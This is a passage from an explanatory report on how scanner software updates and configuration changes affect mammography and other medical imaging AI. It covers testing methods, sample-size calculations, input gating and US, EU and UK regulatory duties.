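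Simulation requires neither new scans nor a manufacturer's help. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) uses a typical set of changes for CT. Blurring imitates differences in scanner sharpness, and random noise imitates noise from the detector. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image imitates lower resolution, and two further changes alter contrast and brightness.

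To compare AI with radiologists, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues simulated five quality problems in 80 mammograms (40 with cancer, 20 with benign findings and 20 normal). The problems were reduced sharpness, two kinds of noise, and contrast that was too high or too low, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025). The study's abstract appears in *Research Presentation Session*, part of the European Society of Radiology's 2025 congress.

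Each problem was set at either the lowest quality radiologists would accept or a realistic quality they would reject. Thirteen radiologists and two commercial AI systems assessed the images. The researchers set each system's threshold so that its specificity on the standard images matched the radiologists'.

| | Radiologists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, standard quality | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
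| AUC, lowest acceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC, unacceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Same recall decision, lowest acceptable quality | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| Same recall decision, unacceptable quality | 82% | 68% | 78% |

Both systems ranked the women less well as image quality fell, but the radiologists' ranking did not worsen. System B still had a higher AUC on unacceptable images than the radiologists had on good ones, so a product that loses accuracy is not necessarily worse than the alternative. The evidence is limited because there were only 80 cases. Of the four drops in AUC, only system B's fall to 0.87 was statistically significant (p = 0.02), though system A's fall to 0.61 came close (p = 0.06).

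### Do simulated losses predict real ones?

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated losses in performance with real ones. The researchers trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on X-rays from another manufacturer's. They also trained models to classify breast density on images from one mammography machine and tested them on images from three others. To reduce the effect of differences between patients, they matched the X-ray groups by age and whether patients had pneumonia, and the mammography groups by breast density.

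They then tried to predict the change in performance without using the real test images. One method altered brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur by a fixed amount. The other used a generative network that redraws a patient's image as if a different scanner had made it, and is meant to preserve the anatomy. The table shows how far the predictions were from the real changes, measured in AUC for mammography and average precision for X-rays. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

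| Real change of equipment | Average error, simple alterations | Average error, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, Philips | 0.041–0.045 | 0.017 |
| Chest X-ray, IDC | 0.031–0.086 | 0.032 |
| Mammography, Senograph 2000D | 0.033–0.040 | 0.031 |
| Mammography, Lorad Selenia | 0.004–0.006 | 0.007 |
| Mammography, Clearview CSm | 0.013–0.019 | 0.003 |

The simple alterations made the mammography models look almost unaffected, although their real performance fell. The generated images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of mammography comparisons and all comparisons between X-ray manufacturers, but they were much less reliable in predicting the size of the change. For the Senograph 2000D, they were hardly better than the simple alterations.

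Another limitation of the generated images matters more for a release decision. The network learned from images made by the target scanners, though it didn't need diagnoses for them. A developer could therefore use this method when it has plenty of unlabeled images from a machine but few confirmed cases, though not for a machine or software version from which it has no images.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared how well driving models labeled the parts of a street scene in artificially degraded photographs and in real bad weather or darkness. Models that did better on the artificially degraded photographs overall also tended to do better in real conditions, with a correlation of 0.76. For individual conditions, the correlation ranged from 0.87 for snow to 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and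 real night scenes, with fog at 0.35. A correlation like this can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the chosen model will lose. The study tested changes in weather and light, but not changes of camera.

Simulation can even give misleading results. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports a model that performed no better than chance on unaltered CT images from an outside collection, with an AUC of 0.47. When the researchers added simulated noise, the AUC rose to between 0.64 and 0.75. They warn against concluding that noisier scans are better, and attribute the result to the model's sensitivity to the type of input. A developer that tested only the altered images would have missed the failure on the unaltered ones.

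If a model performs much worse in simulation, that is a good reason to improve it, but a small simulated drop in performance is not enough to approve the model for a new machine.

### Probes and silent runs

A probe takes little work once the developer has images from several known machines. As described earlier, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the machine's traces. A negative result can also mislead. When Carloni and colleagues plotted the features of the encoder UNI in two dimensions, images from different scanners did not form separate groups, although they did for the other encoders. But their measurements showed that UNI's results did depend on the scanner. Probes are more useful for deciding the order of tests. If a classifier can easily distinguish images made with a new software version from older ones, that version should be tested first.

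In a silent run, the product processes a hospital's real images but nobody acts on its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines these tests as prospective, meaning they use new patients as they arrive. A developer can get a faster answer by running the product on images from the past few months. *Artificial intelligence in context* notes that hospitals can also use silent runs to choose thresholds and check that the product fits their workflow. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software in which the team used the results of a silent run to configure the product and prepare its safety documents.

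A silent run is the only one of these tests that combines a hospital's actual patients, staff and machines. It can reveal a badly placed threshold within weeks, but finding missed cancers takes much longer because some surface only years later. Older images already have known outcomes, but they often come from software that the hospital no longer uses. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent evaluation is not yet standardized. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance.

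### What should count as a pass?

A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that two machines are equivalent, though developers sometimes treat it as proof. In Verboom's study, system A's AUC fell by 0.04 on images of the lowest acceptable quality, with a p-value of 0.47. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a serious loss.

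A rule based on significance also makes it easier to pass with a small study. Suppose a new machine raises the share of women flagged from 10% to 15%, and the developer tests 200 women on each machine. About two times in three, the difference will not be significant and the product will pass.

An equivalence test avoids this. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a margin, such as 2 percentage points, based on what a clinic could tolerate. The product passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. With 200 women per machine, the interval would be at least about 12 points wide, so the product could not pass. The developer has to apply the rule to each configuration separately, at the threshold that customers will use.

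The required sample size depends on the design. Suppose the product flags 10% of women on both machines, and the developer wants a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points and a 95% confidence interval. With different women on each machine, the number needed per machine is:

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 5,850

The 1.96 comes from the confidence interval. The 1.645 comes from requiring a 90% chance of passing, which allows a 5% chance of missing the margin on each side. The total is about 11,700 women.

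If the same women are imaged on both machines, only those whose answer changes contribute to the uncertainty. When a share *d* of women get different answers, with equally many changes in each direction, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × d / 0.02²

| Design | Women who get different answers | Women needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different women on each machine | – | 11,700 |
| Same women on both | 10% | 3,250 |
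| Same women on both | 4% | 1,300 |
| Same women on both | 2% | 650 |

These figures assume that the machines truly flag the same share. If the true difference is 1 point, which is still inside the margin, the developer needs more than three times as many women in either design.

The AI can miss more cancers even if the share of women it flags stays the same, so the developer also needs a margin for sensitivity. This is hard to test because cancers are scarce. Suppose sensitivity is 85% and may fall by at most 5 points. For a 90% chance of passing, the developer would need about 1,070 women with cancer on each machine. If the developer could instead process the same raw images with both versions of the software, and 6% of the cancers got different answers, about 250 women with cancer would be enough. Screening in northeast Scotland finds that many in about 20 months.

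### Refusing untested equipment

A developer can use input gating to restrict a product to the configurations it was tested on. The product reads the machine model, software version and processing settings from each image's header, compares them with a list of tested configurations, and rejects images that don't match. This would have stopped Mia from scoring images from version 1.8 in Scotland until someone had tested that version.

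The gate relies on the header, and the UK audit found that headers can be incomplete or hard to interpret. Software that removes patients' names may also delete private tags, the manufacturer's own fields that often describe the processing. Even an accurate header can miss a change that affects the image. A service engineer might change a setting that the header does not record, or a sensor might start to fail while every field stays the same. The gate will also reject an image with a new version number, even if the new version doesn't change the image.

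The developer can guard against some of this by also checking the pixels. If the configuration recognized by a classifier doesn't match the header, the product can reject the image or prompt a check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes tools that inspect the images, built with data from 39 centers in seven countries. Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope that the team wanted AI models to flag images whose quality they can't handle.

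Refusing to assess poor-quality images can burden patients, as Google found with an earlier system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected about a fifth of the retinal photographs for not meeting its quality standard, many of them taken in poorly lit rooms. Patients whose photographs were rejected could face a trip to a specialist, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

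That system checked image quality, not headers, but rejecting images because of their headers would create the same problem wherever a clinic has no other way to read them. Rejected images are also not always useless. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance*, about 21% of 19,408 photographs from eight types of camera were too poor to grade by the study's standard, yet the algorithm was more accurate on them than the human graders.

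When the gate refuses a screen, a breast screening service can fall back on two radiologists, so a refusal mostly adds work. If an AI saves 40% of the reading and its gate refuses the 18% of screens that come from newly upgraded machines, the saving falls to 33%. Once every machine has the new software, the saving falls to zero, and the service needs enough radiologists to take on the extra reading at short notice.

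### A test plan for one product

Suppose a developer wants to sell a breast screening product for one model of mammography machine. Its customers use software version 7 or 8, each with preset A or B, which makes four configurations. The developer set the threshold on version 7 with preset A, the reference configuration.

1. The developer writes down its pass criteria. For each other configuration, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of women flagged must lie between −2 and +2 points. The interval for the change in sensitivity must lie entirely above −5 points.
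2. It retrains the model without images from version 8, tests it on them, and adds simulated blur, noise and contrast changes. A large loss sends the model back for improvement. A small loss earns no credit toward passing.
3. Twenty machines at several hospitals save raw images from 1,300 women in routine screening and 250 women with cancer, none of whom supplied training images. The manufacturer's software turns each raw image into all four versions, and the product scores them at its fixed threshold.
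4. Hospitals run the product silently on 500 women for each listed configuration. This measures a flagged share of 10% to within about 2.6 points, which is too coarse to confirm the margin but would expose a jump like the one in Scotland.
5. The developer programs the gate to accept only the configurations that passed.

Suppose that version 8 with preset B raises the flagged share by 2.2 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.3. It fails, even though the true change could be less than 2 points. The other configurations pass. The developer can then make this claim:

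> Switching from version 7 with preset A to either version 7 with preset B or version 8 with preset A changes the share of women flagged by less than 2 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by less than 5 percentage points. This applies to this machine model at the tested dose settings and the product's fixed threshold. The 95% confidence interval for each configuration lies within these margins, based on women screened on 20 machines. The product does not accept any other configuration.

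The claim is about averages across those machines, so an individual machine could still do worse. It also doesn't cover version 9. The developer could test that version within days by reprocessing the stored raw images, but to do so before customers upgrade, it would need the manufacturer to supply the new software early.

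## Who must check the equipment, and what do regulators require?

An AI developer can't secure early access to new software on its own. It answers for its own product, but the equipment manufacturer and the hospital control the images that the product receives. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude from their UK audit that all three share responsibility for the results with the medical physics services that test the machines. For that to work, someone has to notice a change and tell the others.

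### Who can notice a change, and when

| Party | What it controls | First chance to notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment manufacturer | Detector, processing software, updates | Before release, if it runs AI products on images made with the new software |
| AI developer | Model, threshold, list of accepted equipment | When the first image with a new version number arrives, if the product reads the header |
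| Hospital | Choice of machine, presets, dose, often the date of an upgrade | In the first days after an upgrade, if it tracks the share of patients flagged |
| Medical physics service | Routine equipment tests | At its next visit |
| Regulator | Permission to sell, incident reports | After someone recognizes a problem and reports it |

The equipment manufacturer could find a problem first, but it may not know which AI products its customers use. Most manufacturers publish notes on what an update changes, though Mackenzie and colleagues found that the notes are not always complete.

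Even specialists can disagree about which software update changed an AI system's results. The Scottish researchers linked the jump in Mia's recall rate to version 1.8, whereas Mackenzie and colleagues attributed it to version 1.10.0.412.

Medical physicists would usually find out later. The department that supplied the audit's long-term records typically tests each machine every six months, and physics departments generally do little routine testing of image processing. Finding out late can be a problem because hospitals sometimes can't reverse an upgrade.

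A hospital can detect a large change in the share of patients its AI flags sooner than a small one. Suppose a screening unit sees 250 women a week and its AI normally flags 10% of them, or 25 women, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.7. If an upgrade raises the share to 30%, the AI flags about 75 women in the first week, an increase too large to attribute to chance. If the share rises only to 12%, the unit needs about ten weeks of data for a 90% chance of detecting the change.

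A rise in missed cancers takes much longer to detect. If sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%, the unit needs about 157 women with cancer to have the same 90% chance of detecting the change. At six cancers per 1,000 women, reaching that number takes two years.

### United States: a draft on equipment and a final rulebook for planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI before sale. Most products take the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest need premarket approval.

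FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft in January 2025, is the main document on what developers should submit. FDA listed finalizing it as a second-tier goal for fiscal 2026. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the agency made it a top priority on October 1, 2026, for the following 12 months. FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would contain only recommendations for developers, except where it cites a law or regulation.

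In the draft, the FDA warns that a model can learn features unique to particular scanners, and that results can be misleading when one instrument supplied all the images of sick patients. It also warns that the systems that supply a product's inputs may change without its users noticing. The table lists the draft's main recommendations on equipment alongside the related binding requirements.

| Subject | Recommended in the draft | Already binding |
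|---|---|---|
| Compatible equipment | List the compatible machines, or a specification they must meet, and the acceptable acquisition protocols | Provide adequate directions for use |
| Testing | Describe the machines and protocols behind the test data, and report results by type of equipment, such as camera brand | Validate the design for its intended use |
| After release | Monitor shifts in input data and performance, and plan how to respond | Manage risks through a quality system, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |

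A developer could follow the first recommendation by listing machine models, but that list would not distinguish version 1.7 from version 1.8 of the same machine's software. FDA also recommends describing the system configuration needed to keep inputs consistent with the product's validation. That description could include software versions, but FDA does not specifically ask for them in the draft.

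Results broken down by equipment can also be weak evidence. FDA asks only for reasonable numbers of patients in each subgroup, not enough to prove performance there, unless the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If one make of scanner supplied 30 of the cancers and the product found 85% of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

FDA also recommends testing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the inputs, where the risk justifies it. A developer can foresee that a scanner will get new software, even if it can't foresee how that software will affect the images.

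FDA accepts that developers can't fully control where their products run, and that testing before release may not control every risk. But it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device do. It may require a plan for a De Novo product or make one a condition of premarket approval. A 510(k) product can therefore reach the market without FDA having reviewed how its developer would notice a scanner update. The developer must still run a quality system, under revised rules that took effect on February 2, 2026.

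Rules on changes to a product are more developed. A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and how its manufacturer will test them, and FDA reviews the plan before the device is sold. FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI products is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that the guidance covers all three routes to market and describes when a change still needs a new submission.

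The guidance is nonbinding, but the plans have a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer make changes that follow an authorized plan without submitting another application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, as well as labeling or certain notification requirements.

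An AI developer could propose a plan for handling new scanner software. The plan would state which raw images the developer will reprocess, what margins the results must meet, and when the developer may add the version to its list or set a new threshold. If FDA authorized the plan, the developer would avoid a regulatory delay after each update, but would still need to hear about the update and obtain the software.

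FDA staff explained in a webinar that Section 515C also covers other kinds of device. A scanner manufacturer could therefore get FDA authorization for a plan to update its own scanners. That authorization would not by itself mean that anyone had tested the updates with another company's AI.

### European Union: device rules now, AI rules later

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has applied since May 2021 to manufacturers of both scanners and diagnostic software. If a manufacturer intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe and must not impair either device's performance. The manufacturer must state any restrictions on the combination on the label or in the instructions. It must also collect evidence on the product after sale and report serious incidents.

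These duties cover unfamiliar equipment, but they set no minimum number of scanners and no limit on how much sensitivity may change. They also depend on how each manufacturer intends its product to be used. An AI developer clearly intends its product for use with mammography machines, but a machine's manufacturer may intend its images only for human readers and so have less reason to check how an update affects AI.

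The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs an outside conformity assessment under the device rules. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their lives, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Their instructions must state their accuracy. The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely to technical standards and the developer's assessment.

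The Act also requires hospitals and other organizations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the instructions and tell the developer about certain risks. If they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty might apply to a hospital that selects an unusual processing preset, though the Act does not mention scanner settings.

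These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 text set their start date as August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main source of binding duties in December 2026.

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), the two laws together extend assessment beyond a model's performance to its risk management, documentation, clinical evidence, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The review still recommends independent validation in the clinical setting where a hospital will use the product.

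### United Kingdom: device law and screening practice

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, amendments covering Great Britain have set stricter rules for how manufacturers monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. Like the EU's rules, they do not prescribe tests for each scanner configuration.

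The MHRA also joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for change control plans, as Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reports. The principles are goals for regulators and developers and add no legal duties.

The breast screening program's quality control protocol recommends regularly imaging a phantom and scoring the result. This tests the mammography machine but not how an AI product responds to it. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore propose independent testing of each AI product's robustness, another test at installation, and monitoring for as long as the product is in use. They also recommend that a screening unit set up all its machines in the same way, which would leave fewer configurations to test.

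### What hospitals and researchers can find out

A hospital choosing a product would want to know whether anyone has tested it on the machine and software the hospital uses. Public records often contain little evidence even of broader clinical testing. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites an analysis by Sivakumar and colleagues of products that the FDA had authorized by June 2024. Of 717 radiology devices with available documents, 208 (29%) had been tested clinically and 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively. The review does not report how many summaries named the scanner makes or software versions.

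FDA's draft might not fill this gap. It recommends that public summaries include the size and source of the datasets, the patients' demographics and the model's limitations, but it does not specifically list scanner makes or software versions for these summaries. The draft does recommend that the product's labeling report performance by data collection equipment, so hospitals could find details on the label that may be missing from the public summaries researchers compare.

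Incident reports are also an unreliable measure of how often equipment changes impair AI products. If a product flags too many women after an upgrade, staff may notice only a heavier workload. If it flags too few, nothing looks wrong until the missed cancers are found, and someone then has to connect them with an upgrade that may have happened years earlier.

Mackenzie and colleagues use the Scottish study as their example of an update disrupting an AI product, and they mention no recall or incident report for a similar failure. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because perhaps few hospitals track each machine's results as the Scottish researchers did.

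### Five ways to close the gap

The Scottish case is a useful test of the main proposals, because both the preset threshold and the later software upgrade caused trouble.

| Proposal | Who has to act | Would it have helped in Scotland? |
|---|---|---|
| List of supported configurations | AI developer | Yes, if the list included software versions and the product enforced it |
| Advance notice of updates | Equipment manufacturer | Only if someone then tested the new version |
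| Shared national test set | Screening program | Yes, if it held raw images and the manufacturer's new software was available |
| Local acceptance test | Hospital and physicists | It would have exposed the preset threshold, but not the upgrade unless the hospital repeated the test |
| Continuous monitoring | Hospital or AI developer | Yes, soon after each machine's upgrade |

A list enforced by input gating gives the most direct protection, but it burdens the hospital whenever the product rejects images. Advance notice would ease that burden by giving the developer time to test a new version before the old one disappears. The notice would have to include the software itself, or images processed with it, because release notes alone can't show how a model's scores will change. Manufacturers may object to sharing unreleased software with other companies, particularly if they sell competing AI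 products. A national testing center could receive the software in confidence instead.

The UK already has something close to a shared test set in its PERFORMS scheme, which gives human readers difficult mammograms with known outcomes. Researchers ran two versions of a commercial AI product on 600 of these cases and found no significant difference between their AUCs (0.93 and 0.94). This is a quick way to check an update to the AI, but it can't check an update to the scanner because the test images have already been through older processing software.

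A set of raw images would work for both kinds of update, but only while the detectors that made them resemble those in use. The organizers would also have to keep the images from developers, who could otherwise tune their products to the test.

### Central or local testing?

Central testing avoids repeating the same work. The UK audit covered 498 machines but only 36 combinations of machine model and software version. One center could test each new version once, using images from several hundred women with cancer, and share the result with every hospital. It could also employ specialists and negotiate with manufacturers, which a small screening unit would struggle to do.

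A central test can miss conditions specific to one hospital, such as its own processing preset, a higher dose setting, a failing detector or different patients. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of mammography AI varies too much between studies for a new program to rely on the average, and that the program must validate a product locally before using it.

The main objection to local testing is that many sites lack the data and staff. Mackenzie and colleagues think a center is unlikely to have enough annotated cases to retrain a model, though it could use a local set to adjust the threshold. Even collecting that set can take more than a year if it needs 200 cancers, as it did in Scotland. If regulators required every site to prove a model's sensitivity on its own patients, small hospitals might have to do without AI, or run tests too small to detect a serious loss of sensitivity.

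Small sites can still monitor the share of patients flagged, which needs no diagnoses. But frequent false alarms would soon lead staff to ignore the warnings. One common safeguard is to raise an alarm only when a week's count is more than three standard deviations above normal. With a normal share of 10%, the limits would be:

| Where the count is kept | Women per week | Normally flagged | Alarm above |
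|---|---|---|---|
| Small unit | 50 | 5 | 11 (23%) |
| Large unit | 250 | 25 | 39 (16%) |
| 20 large units together | 5,000 | 500 | 563 (11%) |

Pooling makes the alarm much more sensitive to a change that affects every unit, but it can hide a change at a single unit. If an upgrade at one large unit triples its flagged share to 30%, the pooled count rises only from 500 to 550 and stays below the limit. The unit's own count rises from 25 to 75 and sets off its alarm at once.

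A national service should therefore group the data by machine model, software version and preset, as well as by hospital. It could then notice that a modest rise at several small units began with the same update. Grouping would help even more with missed cancers. Twenty large units on the same new software would together see 157 women with cancer, the number in the earlier example, in about five weeks, while one unit would take two years. Some of the diagnoses would arrive later.

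This suggests dividing the work between a central body and individual hospitals. The central body would test new versions and look for lost sensitivity across many hospitals. Each hospital would check its threshold at installation and after every upgrade, and monitor the share of its images that the AI flags. These local checks require a few weeks of images and someone to look at the counts, which is more realistic for a small site than a full accuracy study. The central body would still depend on accurate image headers and manufacturers' cooperation.
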